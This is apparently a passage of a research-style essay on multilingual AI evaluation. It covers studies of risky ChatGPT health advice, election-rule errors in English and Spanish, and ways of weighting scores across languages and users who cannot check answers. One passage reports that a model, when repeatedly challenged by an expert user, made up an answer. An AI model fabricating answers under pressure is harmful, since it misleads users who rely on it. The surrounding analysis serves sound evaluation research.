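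| High-risk share | All health conversations | Those with a history, scored without it | The same, scored with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 21.5% | 29.3% | 44.4% |
| Nigeria | 20.6% | 38.3% | 51.8% |
| Brazil | 22.3% | 26.1% | 42.7% |
| Pakistan | 26.3% | 36.5% | 51.1% |

In one conversation, ChatGPT advised against tuberculosis screening for a baby exposed to the disease. In another, it suggested diet and exercise to someone with severe anaemia who needed urgent care. A third reply recommended heavy weight training, which looked harmless until the rater learned that the user had had surgery on the small intestine. The user knew about the surgery but would have caught the error only by also knowing that the surgery made the exercises dangerous.

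Knowing the history raised the rating for likelihood of harm by 0.55 to 0.73 points, but the rating for severity by only 0.32 to 0.39. This makes sense, because likelihood depends more than severity does on who follows the advice. Clinicians could therefore rate the severity of most errors from the text alone, but they would need to know something about the users to rate likelihood.

A high-risk rating doesn't mean the answer was false. One of the researchers read 128 high-risk conversations and found incorrect or harmful advice in 61. In 56, including some of the same conversations, ChatGPT failed to send the user to a professional or played down the urgency. The rating method gives credit for telling people to see a doctor, whether or not they can reach one in time.

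The rates rose with successive ChatGPT models. In Nigeria, they went from 4.6% for GPT-3.5 to 30.4% for GPT-5.1, then fell to 10.0% for GPT-5.2. Part of the rise could come from scoring whole conversations, since longer ones have more chances to include a high-risk reply. If every reply had a 3% chance of a high-risk rating, 14% of five-reply conversations would contain one, compared with 26% of ten-reply conversations. The researchers suggest that conversations with newer models may be longer. In every country, conversations with GPT-5 mini were high-risk more often (30% to 41%) than those with the full GPT-5 (19% to 24%), although the two models may have had different users.

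No clinician checked the ratings, and nobody knows whether the users noticed the errors or acted on them. The participants also do not represent their countries. They came from Clickworker, a site for paid online tasks, and about two-thirds were men. All were comfortable online, so many could probably have looked things up.

The health study doesn't report results by language, but most of the conversations were probably in English or Portuguese. In their companion paper, *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), Roy Chowdhury and Garimella report that at least 85% of Nigerian conversations in every category were in English, with the lowest share in those where people mainly express feelings or reflections. They also note that people who use AI mainly through WhatsApp don't appear in the data. The study is evidence of risky advice in well-resourced languages, and a parent who writes in Hausa may get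 worse advice.

### Whether medical answers should agree across languages

Gabriel and colleagues scored both languages against Nigerian guidelines, so a correct answer was the same in English and Hausa. In *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions*, Bui, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues (2026) describe a disagreement over whether medical answers should change with the language. Most makers of multilingual medical tests translate the questions, keep the original answers and treat any difference between languages as an error. Their critics reply that language and culture are entangled, and that a good answer may depend on local practice.

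Medical practice differs between countries. American guidelines use a tool with about ten variables to judge who needs treatment for osteoporosis, while German-speaking countries use one with more than 50. Bui and colleagues also describe a chatbot for women in India that lost marks on a benchmark because its dietary advice didn't match a list of fish sold in the United States.

In a survey of 348 professionals in Germany, Spain and the United States, only 19% of anthropologists wanted the same answer in every language, compared with 61% of language-technology researchers and 54% of medical professionals. Among medical professionals, the share ranged from 65% in Germany to 43% in the United States. Nobody has yet tested whether patients make better decisions when the answer is the same in every language.

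Separating language from place resolves much of the dispute. A drug acts on the malaria parasite the same way everywhere, but the recommended drug depends on the country. A Hausa speaker in Niger needs Niger's guidelines, and a Spanish speaker may be in Madrid or rural Mexico. The assistant should find out where the person is, then give the same medical advice in any language, adapting only the wording and examples. A test maker can check this by naming a country in every question whose answer varies by country. Sole-source users have the most to lose from a mix-up, because they can't tell that an answer was meant for another country.

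The type of error can also depend on the language. *Large Language Model Chatbot Responses to Cancer Survivorship Questions in Hong Kong* reports that the safety problems in English answers came from services that didn't fit the local setting, while answers in Traditional Chinese recommended unproven additional therapies. A patient may discover with a phone call that a service is unsuitable, but may not notice for months that a recommended therapy is unproven.

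### Voting rules in English and Spanish

Voting rules leave less room for argument, because a state's law is the same whatever language the voter reads. De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026), in *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, tested six models for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation that studies extremism and disinformation. They asked each model 20 questions about each of ten US states in both English and Spanish, which gave 2,400 answers. Fifteen of the questions were practical, such as how to vote by mail, and five contained or implied a misleading claim about elections.

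Analysts checked the practical answers against official sources. They found 71% accurate and complete in English and 55% in Spanish, a gap of 16 points. (The report gives it as 14 at one point.)

| Accurate and complete | English | Points lower in Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 89% | 7 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 84% | more than 20 |
| Grok 4.3 | 66% | 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64% | 14 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 63% | 23 |
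| Muse Spark | 61% | 23 |

The share of outdated or inaccurate answers was 12% in English and 18% in Spanish. About two-thirds of the gap came from answers that were correct on the main point but left out something that could prevent the person from voting, such as a deadline or the option of a provisional ballot for someone without identification. Such an answer may contain no false statements, so a test that checks only for false statements would miss the problem. A voter is also unlikely to notice the omission, since nothing in the answer looks wrong. Raising the confidence threshold might not help, because the model's confidence in what it did say may be justified.

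When questions contained misleading claims, the models rejected the claims in 91% of English answers and 89% of Spanish ones. A developer who tested only resistance to misinformation would have concluded that Spanish speakers were getting nearly the same service as English speakers.

Errors with the same label also differed greatly in severity. In Arizona, voters whose signature doesn't match the one on file have five calendar days after Election Day to fix the problem. Five of the six models gave the old limit of five business days. In 2026 the correct deadline was Sunday, November 8, but the old limit would have put it on Tuesday, November 10. A voter who trusted the answer and tried to fix the problem on Monday would have been too late.

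All six models wrongly stated, in at least one language, that a missing or incorrect date on the envelope could by itself invalidate a Pennsylvania mail ballot. A court had ruled otherwise in 2025. A voter who reads the wrong answer before mailing the ballot will just take more care with the date, while one who reads it afterwards may worry needlessly, or call the election office and learn the truth.

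Most voters can call their election office to check an answer independently, if they know they need to. An assistant can remind them by ending its answer with the office's number or website. The States United Democracy Center's *AI and Elections* examined nearly 1,000 responses from ChatGPT and Google's AI, collected in late 2025 and early 2026, and found that the assistants directed voters to their state's official election website less than half the time.

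De la Fuente and colleagues asked each question only once per model and language. They chose states where rules had changed or were in dispute, so the error rates are probably higher than they would be for the country as a whole. They tested every model except Meta's Muse Spark through developer interfaces, which may lack the instructions and election safeguards built into the apps. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* describes work with partners to direct people to reliable voting information. A test of the app itself in both languages, shortly before an election, could show whether this helps Spanish speakers as much as English speakers.

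## Ways of combining scores from many languages

A developer can report scores for English and Spanish side by side, but anyone choosing between two models tested in 42 languages will want to combine the scores. Every way of doing so involves a judgement about whose results matter most, even if nobody states it. *How Linguistically Fair Are Multilingual Pre-Trained Language Models?* (Choudhury and Deshpande, 2021) examined how researchers chose a model when none was best in every language. The researchers usually took a plain average across languages, and Choudhury and Deshpande found no paper that formally justified this.

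An invented example shows how much depends on the choice. Three languages have 900, 90 and 10 million speakers, and for now nobody speaks more than one of them. These are the percentages of questions that two systems get right:

| Language | Speakers | System 1 | System 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 900 million | 95 | 92 |
| Middle | 90 million | 85 | 86 |
| Small | 10 million | 50 | 75 |

### Counting people or counting languages

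Blasi, Anastasopoulos and Neubig (2021), in *Systematic Inequalities in Language Technology Performance across the World's Languages*, proposed a family of measures that puts the judgement into a single number, $\tau$. They first divide a system's score in each language $l$ by the best possible score, which gives its usefulness $u_l$. They then add up the results, with a weight for each language that depends on its number of speakers, $n_l$:

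$$M_\tau=\sum_{l}\frac{n_l^{\tau}}{\sum_{l'}n_{l'}^{\tau}}\;u_l$$

If $\tau=1$, each language's weight is its share of all speakers, so every speaker counts equally. If $\tau=0$, every language has the same weight, because any positive number to the power 0 is 1.

In the example, weighting languages by number of people gives system 1 a score of 0.9 × 95 + 0.09 × 85 + 0.01 × 50 = 93.7, and system 2 gets 91.3. Weighting languages equally reverses the order, with 76.7 for system 1 and 84.3 for system 2. The systems tie at about $\tau=0.5$, where both score 89.4.

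Counting every language equally gives each speaker of the small language 90 times the weight of a speaker of the large one. If every person asks one question, system 2 gives 27 million more wrong answers than system 1 in the large language and 3.4 million fewer in the other two. Someone who prefers system 2 has to believe that avoiding the 3.4 million matters more than avoiding the 27 million, perhaps because most of the 3.4 million would go to people who already get a wrong answer half the time.

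The value of $\tau$ also affects which languages a developer should work on first. Blasi and colleagues found that counting people favours large languages such as Mandarin, Hindi and Spanish, which existing technology already handles fairly well. Values between 0 and 1 favour languages such as Amharic, Bengali and Yoruba, and counting languages favours those of very small communities, such as Warlpiri and North Sami. *GlobalBench* (Song, Cui and colleagues, 2023), a leaderboard for language technology, uses $\tau=0.4$ to rank neglected languages. With that value, system 1's score would rise by 5.3 points if it made no errors in the small language, and by 3.2 points if it made none in the large one. If people were counted instead, the gains would be 0.5 and 4.5 points.

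Most published results give each language equal weight. Igbo appears to count as much as English in the Global MMLU average that Anthropic reports. *Is Jev a Good Multilingual Judge?* (2026) weights 47 language varieties equally when averaging one of its measures. *The AI Language Proficiency Monitor* (Pomerenke, Nothnagel and Ostermann, 2025) describes a leaderboard that by default averages over all the languages it covers, up to 200.

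A ranking based on what people type into chatbots weights languages by usage, which is a third kind of weight. *Whose Facts Count?* (2026) examined 600 conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a large collection of chats with AI models. Of these, 76.3% were in English, although English speakers are an estimated 25.9% of internet users. Arabic, Hindi and Indonesian appeared once each. Weighting by usage is partly circular, because people stop using an assistant that works badly in their language, and its bad answers in that language then hardly affect the score.

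### The gap and the Gini coefficient

Some researchers also measure inequality between languages. The simplest measure, used in MultiLoKo, is the gap between the scores for the best and worst languages. This gap is 45 points for system 1 and 17 for system 2.

The gap depends on only two languages, however many the test covers. Khanuja, Ruder and Talukdar (2022), in *Evaluating the Diversity, Equity and Inclusion of NLP Technology*, proposed the Gini coefficient instead, which economists use for inequality of income. GlobalBench adopted it, and *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026) applies it to a model's accuracy across 59 countries. For $n$ languages with scores $y_1,\dots,y_n$, it is

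$$G=\frac{\sum_{i}\sum_{j}|y_i-y_j|}{2n\sum_{i}y_i}$$

A value of 0 means all the scores are equal, and a value near 1 means the system works in hardly any of the languages. System 1's scores differ by 10, 35 and 45 points. The formula counts each difference twice, so $G$ is 180 / (2 × 3 × 230) = 0.13. For system 2 it is 0.045.

Khanuja and colleagues chose the Gini coefficient because it has six properties they wanted. For example, it falls when a strong language loses what a weak one gains, and it rises when someone adds a language with a score of zero. Another property is that it stays the same when every score is multiplied by the same number. A version of system 2 that scored 46, 43 and 37.5 would therefore still have a Gini coefficient of 0.045 and look far more equal than system 1, despite scoring lower in every language. Khanuja and colleagues also report the people-weighted score,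 which would reveal such a system's low scores.

### The worst language

Choudhury and Deshpande recommend a rule based on the work of the philosopher John Rawls, who argued that inequalities are acceptable only if they benefit the people who are worst off. The rule is to choose the model with the highest score in its worst language. In the example, that is system 2, by 75 to 50. If two models tie, the tester compares the scores in their second-worst languages, and so on.

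They also give a reason that does not depend on Rawls. Any weighted average lies between a system's lowest and highest scores, so depending on the weights, system 1 could get anything from 50 to 95 and system 2 from 75 to 92. A developer who doesn't know the right weights, or expects them to change, can rely only on each system's lowest score.

The rule would have changed some published conclusions. Choudhury and Deshpande re-examined results from XTREME, a set of multilingual tests, on which the model XLM-R had the best average in all nine tasks. On three of them, another model, MMTE, scored higher in its worst language than XLM-R did in its own. In labelling parts of speech, XLM-R averaged 72.6 and MMTE 72.3, but XLM-R scored 15.9 in its worst language and MMTE scored 43.1.

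In finding the names of people and places, XLM-R averaged 65.4 and MMTE 58.3, while their worst scores were 1.3 and 3.9. Ranking by worst score would favor MMTE, giving up 7 points of average accuracy for a language in which both models are useless. It therefore seems wiser to look at the worst score alongside an average than to rank models by the worst score alone. Choudhury and Deshpande suggest that leaderboards show rankings under several rules, and that researchers say which one they followed.

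Rawls was concerned with people, but Choudhury and Deshpande deliberately treat each language as a single recipient, so the worst-off users may speak a language with a good score. In *SD-QA*, Faisal, Keshava and colleagues (2021) tested speech recognition on two varieties of Swahili and found an error rate about 10 points higher for Tanzanian speakers than for Kenyan ones. *Measuring justice in machine learning* (2020) questions whether accuracy is the right thing to distribute. None of these rules accounts for whether a speaker can check an answer.

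### Judging a language by what its resources allow

A low score may partly reflect how little text exists in a language. In *Quantifying Language Disparities in Multilingual Large Language Models*, Hu, Vulić and Korhonen (2025) therefore divide each score by a "performance potential", the score that a typical current model would get in that language on that test. They then measure how much this ratio varies between languages by dividing its standard deviation by its mean. They describe the aim as equal opportunity rather than equal outcomes.

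The method corrects for differences in difficulty between tests. Haitian Creole appeared in only one of the 11 datasets, and that dataset was easy. A plain average of its scores put it among the ten best-served languages, whereas the method ranked it 34th.

Applied to the example, the method can give an odd result. Suppose typical models score 95, 85 and 50, exactly like system 1. All of system 1's ratios are then 1 and their variation is zero, which is perfect fairness by this measure. System 2's ratios are 0.97, 1.01 and 1.50, with a variation of 0.21. It counts as less fair because it does unexpectedly well in the small language. (Its average ratio is higher, at 1.16, and Hu and colleagues report that figure too.)

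A bigger difficulty is that the potential comes from existing models, so if every developer neglects a language, its potential is low. The five models that Anthropic compared in February 2026 averaged about 82% in Igbo. If that were the potential, Sonnet 4.6 would have reached 94% of it with a score of 77%, even though Gemini 3 Pro had already scored 88%. The ratio is useful for comparing a developer's work with its competitors', but a wrong answer in Igbo does the same harm to a person who acts on it whether or not other assistants would have made the same mistake.

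### A gap closed by making English worse

Suppose the large language is English, and a developer changes system 1 so that its English score falls from 95 to 85 while the other two scores stay the same. The gap shrinks from 45 points to 35, and the Gini coefficient falls from 0.13 to 0.11. Both measures improve, although 900 million people get worse answers and nobody gets better ones. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) calls this levelling down, and criticises researchers for adopting a strict form of equality that permits it.

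Both averages correctly fall, from 93.7 to 84.7 when counting people and from 76.7 to 73.3 when counting languages. The worst-language score stays at 50, but the tie-break ranks the original system higher once the comparison reaches English. The variation in Hu and colleagues' ratios rises from 0 to 0.05, though it could have fallen if the English score had started well above its potential.

Even the people-weighted measure can mislead if the tester chooses the wrong denominator. Where the best possible score is unknown, Blasi and colleagues divide by the score of the best-performing language. A tester comparing two systems needs to use the same denominator for both. With separate denominators, the original system 1 would get 93.7 / 95, or 98.6%, and the worsened one would get 84.7 / 85, or 99.6%.

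A lower English score is not always levelling down. System 2 scores 3 points lower than system 1 in the large language, but it serves speakers of the other two languages better.

### A language with 100 test items

Suppose the small language has only 100 test questions and the others have thousands. System 2's score of 75 then has a standard error of 4.3 points, so its true accuracy could easily be anywhere from 67% to 83%. This adds a standard error of only 0.04 points to the score that weights languages by number of people, and 1.4 points to the score that weights them equally. The worst-language score and the gap each have the full standard error of 4.3 points. An error of that size would change system 2's Gini coefficient from 0.045 to about 0.03 or 0.06, and its ratio of 1.50 by about 0.09.

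System 2's 25-point lead in the small language is too large to be due to chance, but a 5-point lead could well be.

With many languages, chance also widens the gap between the best and worst scores, as in MultiLoKo. *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (Lum, Zhang and Bower, 2022) showed that other common measures of disparity are also too high when groups have few test items. In 2025 the AI Language Proficiency Monitor used only ten questions per model, task and language. With so few questions, a model with a true accuracy of 80% in each of 100 languages would probably score just 40% or 50% in at least one.

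Lum and colleagues correct for this by subtracting the average sampling variance from the variance between groups. Suppose a model's scores in 42 languages have a standard deviation of 5 points, or a variance of 25. If accuracy is about 80% and each language has 100 questions, chance accounts for 16 of that 25. The remaining 9 corresponds to a true standard deviation of 3 points.

This correction shows how unequal a model is overall, but not which language is truly the worst. Identifying that language takes more questions, and 400 would halve the standard error. Choudhury and Deshpande advise researchers to consider excluding outlying languages with unreliable test sets, but doing so also removes the speakers of those languages from the result.

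### Speakers who also use English

Suppose that 6 million of the 10 million people who speak the small language also speak English, the large one, in which system 1 answers 95% of questions correctly. If all 6 million ask their questions in English, accuracy for the 10 million rises from 50% to 77% with system 1, and from 75% to 85% with system 2. System 2's advantage shrinks from 25 points to 8 for the whole group, but stays at 25 for the 4 million who speak only the small language.

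Hu and colleagues' ratios, the gap, the Gini coefficient, the worst-language score and the average that weights languages equally don't use speaker numbers. They would all be the same whether every speaker of the small language knew English or none did.

Measures that count people rely on speaker numbers, and the usual figures can count the same person more than once. Khanuja and colleagues added up first-, second- and third-language speakers for 23 languages in India. Their counts come to about 1,566 million, whereas the 2011 census recorded about 1,210 million people. *Language Equality has a Price* (2026), a study of European languages, also includes second-language speakers where its source reports them. When second languages are included, someone who speaks Hindi and English counts twice, while someone who speaks only Santali counts once, although the Santali speaker has fewer alternatives.

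It would be better to count each person once, in the language they would use for the question. In the example, this changes the people-weighted scores very little, to 93.9 and 91.4. Few surveys record which language that is, and it may depend on the subject. Close to 80% of the world's population does not speak English, according to Pomerenke and colleagues, so most people could not use it.

### A language left out of the test

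If nobody writes a test for the small language, a tester can leave that language out of the combined score or count it as zero. Each cell gives system 1's result first and system 2's second.

| | All three tested | Small one ignored | Small one counted as zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting people | 93.7 / 91.3 | 94.1 / 91.5 | 93.2 / 90.5 |
| Counting languages | 76.7 / 84.3 | 90.0 / 89.0 | 60.0 / 59.3 |
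| Worst language | 50 / 75 | 85 / 86 | 0 / 0 |
| Gap | 45 / 17 | 10 / 6 | 95 / 92 |
| Gini coefficient | 0.13 / 0.04 | 0.03 / 0.02 | 0.35 / 0.34 |

Ignoring the small language puts system 1 ahead on the count of languages and almost eliminates system 2's lead on the worst-language score. It also gives the developer of system 1 a reason not to test the small language, because testing it would lower the system's average from 90 to 77. Hu and colleagues' method doesn't solve this problem, because it can't estimate the potential of a language without scores.

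GlobalBench counts untested languages as zero, so adding a test can only raise the average. This gives researchers a reason to build tests for neglected languages, but the results mostly reflect how many languages have a test. For finding names in text, GlobalBench had results in 60 of 6,671 languages and a Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality, of 0.992. If all 60 scores had been identical, the coefficient would still have been 0.991. Among the 60 languages alone, it is only about 0.11.

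Zero is also a poor estimate of a model's score in an untested language. A tester can avoid guessing those scores by reporting the scores for tested languages separately from the share of people those languages cover. GlobalBench also publishes that share, which for the name-finding task was 59% of the world's population, counted by first language.

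## Whether users who cannot check should count for more

Suppose an assistant gives two parents the same wrong dose of a medicine. One parent shows the answer to a pharmacist, who spots the mistake. The other has nobody to ask and gives the dose. An accuracy score counts two equal errors, and so does every way of combining scores across languages that ignores catch rates. The case for counting the second error more heavily has three premises and a conclusion:

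1. A truthfulness score should track the harm that false answers do.
2. A false answer does more harm when nobody catches it.
3. Sole-source users catch fewer errors than other users.
4. Errors in answers to sole-source users should therefore weigh more.

No published work appears to make this argument in full. The chain of premises and the formula that follows from it are reconstructions, but researchers have defended some parts of the argument.

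Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) take the closest published position in *Safe for Whom?*. They asked three leading models for advice on health and money, then had another language model rate the safety of each answer from 1 to 7. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella later applied this method to real conversations. When the rater had no information about the user, answers typically scored 5, or "safe". When it was given a profile of a highly vulnerable user, such as someone isolated, in debt and chronically ill, the same answers scored 3, or "somewhat unsafe".

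Kempermann and colleagues did not validate the ratings against human experts, and they warn that the exact numbers depend on the rater and its instructions. They also don't draw the conclusion above. They want testers to judge answers for different kinds of user, but they don't measure whether those users could check an answer, and they don't weight the groups in an overall score.

Poole-Dayan and colleagues state the third premise when they warn of misinformation reaching the people "least able to identify it". They inferred this from the users' education and command of English and did not test who catches errors. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) offers a little direct evidence. Its researchers fact-checked a sample of 50 and found 12 responses with factual claims, nine of which had at least one error. In two cases the user picked the option with the most mistakes. Another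 user, an expert on Italian comics, kept challenging the model until it made something up, and recognized that the answer was false.

### Expected harm in the three-language example

For each group of users $g$, let $q_g$ be its share of all questions, $e_g$ the share of its answers that are wrong, $c_g$ its catch rate and $s_g$ the severity, meaning the average loss from an error that the user misses. (The average includes cases in which the user misses the error but never acts on the answer.) Then

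$$\text{expected harm} = \sum_g q_g \, e_g \, (1-c_g) \, s_g$$

The two invented systems from the comparison of scoring rules show what the formula does. Their three languages have 900, 90 and 10 million speakers, and everyone asks the same number of questions. Suppose that speakers of the large language catch 80% of errors, speakers of the middle one 50% and speakers of the small one 10%. If every missed error does one unit of harm, the results per 1,000 questions are:

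| Language | Questions | System 1: wrong | System 1: harm | System 2: wrong | System 2: harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 900 | 45 | 9.0 | 72 | 14.4 |
| Middle | 90 | 13.5 | 6.8 | 12.6 | 6.3 |
| Small | 10 | 5 | 4.5 | 2.5 | 2.3 |
| Total | 1,000 | 63.5 | 20.3 | 87.1 | 23.0 |

System 1 still does less harm overall, although half its answers in the small language are wrong. Accounting for catch rates narrows the gap. System 2 gives 37% more wrong answers but does only 13% more harm, because most of its extra errors go to people who usually notice them.

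Suppose a missed error does three times as much harm in the small language as elsewhere, perhaps because its speakers live far from a hospital. System 1's total rises to 29.3 units and system 2's to 27.5, so system 2 now has the lower total. The two systems tie when a missed error does 2.2 times as much harm there.

In the original version, an error in the small language counts 4.5 times as much as one in the large language, because speakers of the small language miss 90% of errors and speakers of the large one miss 20%. This is far below the factor of 90 that results from counting all three languages equally. Harm alone would justify equal weights only if a missed error were 20 times as severe in the small language.

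Severity ratings must also exclude the chance of catching the error. If a nurse rates an error as more severe because the patient has nobody to ask, and a tester then multiplies that rating by $(1-c)$, the score counts the same disadvantage twice.

### Priority to people who are worse off

The harm formula counts a unit of harm as equally bad whoever suffers it. Users who cannot check get extra weight only because a wrong answer is more likely to harm them. Some philosophers would also give extra weight to the harm itself when it falls on people who are badly off.

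In *Equality or Priority?*, the philosopher Parfit defines the Priority View as the claim that "benefiting people matters more the worse off these people are." He illustrates it with a case from Thomas Nagel, in which a parent has one healthy child and one with a painful handicap. If the family moves to the city, where the second child can get special treatment, the children's well-being will be 20 and 10. If they move to a suburb where the first child would flourish, it will be 25 and 9. The suburb produces the larger total. A parent who gives the second child's benefits more than five times the weight of the first child's would choose the city. Parfit says the view doesn't fix the weight, so people have to use their judgement.

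The same reasoning could favour system 2 even if errors are equally severe in every language. Someone who believes that speakers of the small language are worse off, and who gives harm to them more than 2.2 times the usual weight, should choose system 2. The arithmetic is the same as for severity, but although a study of hospital records could show that errors are three times as severe in one language, no study could show how much weight harm to its speakers should get.

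Huemer (2012), in *Against Equality and Priority*, rejects that second kind of weight. He argues that a benefit to someone badly off adds no more to the world's value than an equal benefit to someone well off. One of his three premises is that an outcome with higher average and total well-being, and no more inequality, is better. A reader who agrees with Huemer can still accept the harm argument, because a missed error does more damage than a caught one however well off the user is.

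The two kinds of weight can favour different people. A well-paid engineer working alone at a remote site may have no way to check an answer about a rash, while a poor market trader can ask a sister who is a nurse. The harm argument gives more weight to an error in the engineer's answer, while the Priority View gives more weight to any harm that reaches the trader. Parfit also asks whether priority should go to those who are worse off over their whole lives, those who are worse off now, or those with the most urgent needs. A sole-source user may be in that position for only one evening, so the link with priority is strongest if priority depends on urgent needs.

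Rawls's maximin, the rule Choudhury and Deshpande adapted for choosing models, also favours system 2. It would favour system 2 even if speakers of the small language caught every error, although the harm formula would then give their errors no weight. Maximin also ignores how many extra errors the other speakers receive.

*Differential Privacy, Linguistic Fairness, and Training Data Influence* (2023) sets a different standard, strict equality, by defining linguistic fairness as zero variance in a model's losses across languages. Like the Gini coefficient, this standard permits levelling down, since a model could meet it by getting worse in the languages it handles best. That would raise expected harm, and a supporter of the Priority View would see no improvement in it because nobody would benefit.

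Goodin (1985) gives another reason in *Vulnerabilities and Responsibilities*, arguing that special responsibilities towards other people arise from their vulnerability to us, whether or not we have made a commitment to them. He was defending the welfare state, but the argument extends naturally to assistants. A company that never promised to serve Hausa speakers could owe them particular care once they depend on its answers. This is a reason to find out who depends on an assistant, but it doesn't determine how much weight those users should get in a score.

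### Whether a truthfulness score should measure harm

If a clinic opens near the speakers of the small language and their catch rate rises from 0.1 to 0.5, System 1's expected harm falls from 20.3 units to 18.3, even though its answers haven't changed. A critic could fairly say that the score no longer measures truthfulness. A developer who wants to know whether a new model says fewer false things would first have to remove the clinic's effect from the score.

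The critic is right about the name, because a score that includes catch rates measures expected harm. But a health ministry choosing an assistant needs to know what will happen to patients, and it can't predict that from accuracy alone. Testers should publish the score alongside accuracy.

Choudhury and Deshpande acknowledge a similar limit in their own approach. They note that if a language stands for its users, a system's real value depends on how useful it is to them, which the benchmarks of the time did not measure. Blasi and colleagues also acknowledge that people may not benefit equally from the same measured performance. The first premise seems sound for deciding which system to offer people, but much weaker for tracking whether models are becoming more truthful.

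### How little anyone knows about catch rates

The figures of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1 are invented, and the comparison is sensitive to them. If all errors were equally severe and speakers of the large language caught 90% of them instead of 80%, the two systems would tie at 15.8 units. A tester would need to know the catch rate quite precisely to say which system does less harm.

Existing research is not much help. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, reviewed studies of how people respond to wrong answers from AI. They separate scepticism (suspecting that an answer may be wrong), verification (checking it) and reliance (letting it affect a decision). Nearly all of the 18 studies they list measured reliance, but only six examined verification and two examined scepticism. Someone may check an answer and miss the error, or doubt it and follow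 it anyway, so findings about one step can't be assumed to hold for the others.

Some evidence also suggests that people with plenty of other sources often don't use them. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) cites a survey in which fewer than one in three users verified AI content, and another in which 66% of employees trusted AI output without checking it. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) found a higher rate of checking when they surveyed 1,503 people in the United States for *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*. About 75% of those who answered a question about checking said they did it at least some of the time. The wording probably explains much of the difference, since a person who checks one answer in twenty can truthfully say "sometimes". All three surveys also rely on people's own reports of what they do.

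If speakers of the large language caught only 20% of errors, an error in the small language would count just 1.1 times as much as one in the large language. System 1 would then do clearly better, even if errors in the small language were three times as severe. The extra weight would shrink because everyone else would suffer much more harm, while speakers of the small language would suffer as much as before.

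This is a serious objection to assuming that educated English speakers catch most errors, but it doesn't change the harm formula. The catch rate should be the rate people actually achieve with the sources and habits they have. The formula doesn't distinguish between a person who owns a medical handbook but never opens it and a person who has no handbook, and a wrong dose does the same damage to the child in either household. Some readers may feel that the person who ignores the handbook has a weaker claim to protection. Parfit notes that most egalitarians are unconcerned about inequalities that result from people's own choices.

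Users who can check answers and users who cannot need different remedies. In *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), 38.9% of people said that high-stakes subjects prompted them to double-check an AI's response. An assistant that flags a doubtful dose could persuade more people like them to look it up, but a user with no other source cannot do that. Even for people with other sources, vague warnings do little. Blanchard and colleagues cite an experiment in which the standard notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes had no measurable effect on how far medical students followed its diagnostic advice. Descriptions of where a particular system tends to fail looked more promising.

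Researchers can measure checking behaviour. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) reports an experiment that recorded when people clicked on links or searched the web. With one way of displaying the model's uncertainty, people clicked on links about 20% of the time when the answer was wrong and 12% when it was right. When people saw no uncertainty display, the researchers found no significant difference between wrong and right answers. People who check right answers as often as wrong ones spend much of their effort on correct answers.

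A study of catch rates could give people in Kano and Ohio answers with planted errors, let them use their usual sources, and count how many errors they notice before making a decision. With 200 independent trials in a place where people catch 10% of errors, the standard error would be about 2 percentage points. The questions would have to be hypothetical or harmless, because nobody should risk acting on a planted error about medicine. People may check less carefully when nothing is at stake, so the study would probably somewhat underestimate catch rates for serious decisions.

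### Dropping a language to improve the score

The formula counts only harm. If the developer of system 1 switched it off in the small language, its expected harm would fall from 20.3 units to 15.8. If the system abstained on every question in every language, its expected harm would fall to zero. A company could therefore improve its score by leaving 10 million people without an assistant.

The obvious fix is to count right answers too. If a right answer is worth 1 unit and no answer is worth 0, each question put to system 1 in the small language brings an average benefit of 0.5 units and an average harm of 0.45, so the system is barely worth having. System 2 brings an average benefit of 0.75 units and an average harm of about 0.23, which is a clear net gain.

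With triple severity, system 1's harm rises to 1.35 units per question, far more than its benefit. Its developer should stop offering it in the small language, or make it abstain much more often, until it improves. System 2 is still just worth having, with 0.68 units of harm against 0.75 of benefit. A score that counts both harm and benefit can show whether a company that withdraws a system is abandoning its users or protecting them from harm.

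These figures assume that whatever people would use without the assistant is worth 0. If they would turn to a seller of fake medicines and lose 1 unit on average, then at triple severity even system 1 would be slightly better than no assistant. Björkegren and colleagues studied queries from teachers in Sierra Leone and found that a web page was more likely to contain errors than the chatbot's reply. But an assistant isn't always better than what people already have. Blanchard and colleagues describe a medical experiment in which members of the public who used leading models were no better at identifying conditions than those who used their usual resources, although the models did well on their own.

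Roy Chowdhury and Garimella argue that failures in health advice do the most harm to people with the fewest alternatives, because a missing referral is most harmful where clinicians are hard to reach. Having few alternatives also makes a good answer more valuable to these people, which is a reason to try repairing the assistant before withdrawing it.

### What a single number conceals

A reader who sees only a final score of "20.3" can't tell which catch rates went into it. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026), a method for scoring medical answers, shows how much such a score can depend on judgement. It combines seven kinds of harm, weighting economic harm at 0.10 and epistemic harm, which includes damage to people's trust in expertise, at 0.05. According to its documentation, the weights are a synthesis designed by experts, not the result of any single empirical study. A family that would have to sell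 a goat to pay for an unnecessary test might weight economic harm very differently.

Some researchers leave harm out of the overall score for this reason or a similar one. For *HearsayBench*, Iranmanesh, Lotfi and colleagues (2026) wrote 400 requests for advice from people whose circumstances rule out the usual options, such as a stateless person who risks detention by going to the police. A language model scored the answers of 15 models from 1 to 5 on several qualities. The researchers combined understanding, feasibility, tone and honesty into an overall score but reported physical and social harm separately, because the harm scores did not rise and fall with the others.

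| Score out of 5 (higher is better or safer) | Overall | Physical safety | Social safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 4.39 | 3.48 | 2.68 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 3.60 | 3.05 | 3.07 |

GPT-6.1 Sol has a large lead overall, but its advice is more likely to get someone into trouble with their family, employer or community. A migrant worker whose employer controls her visa might reasonably prefer Kimi K2.6. She can see this difference only because Iranmanesh and colleagues did not combine all their results into one number.

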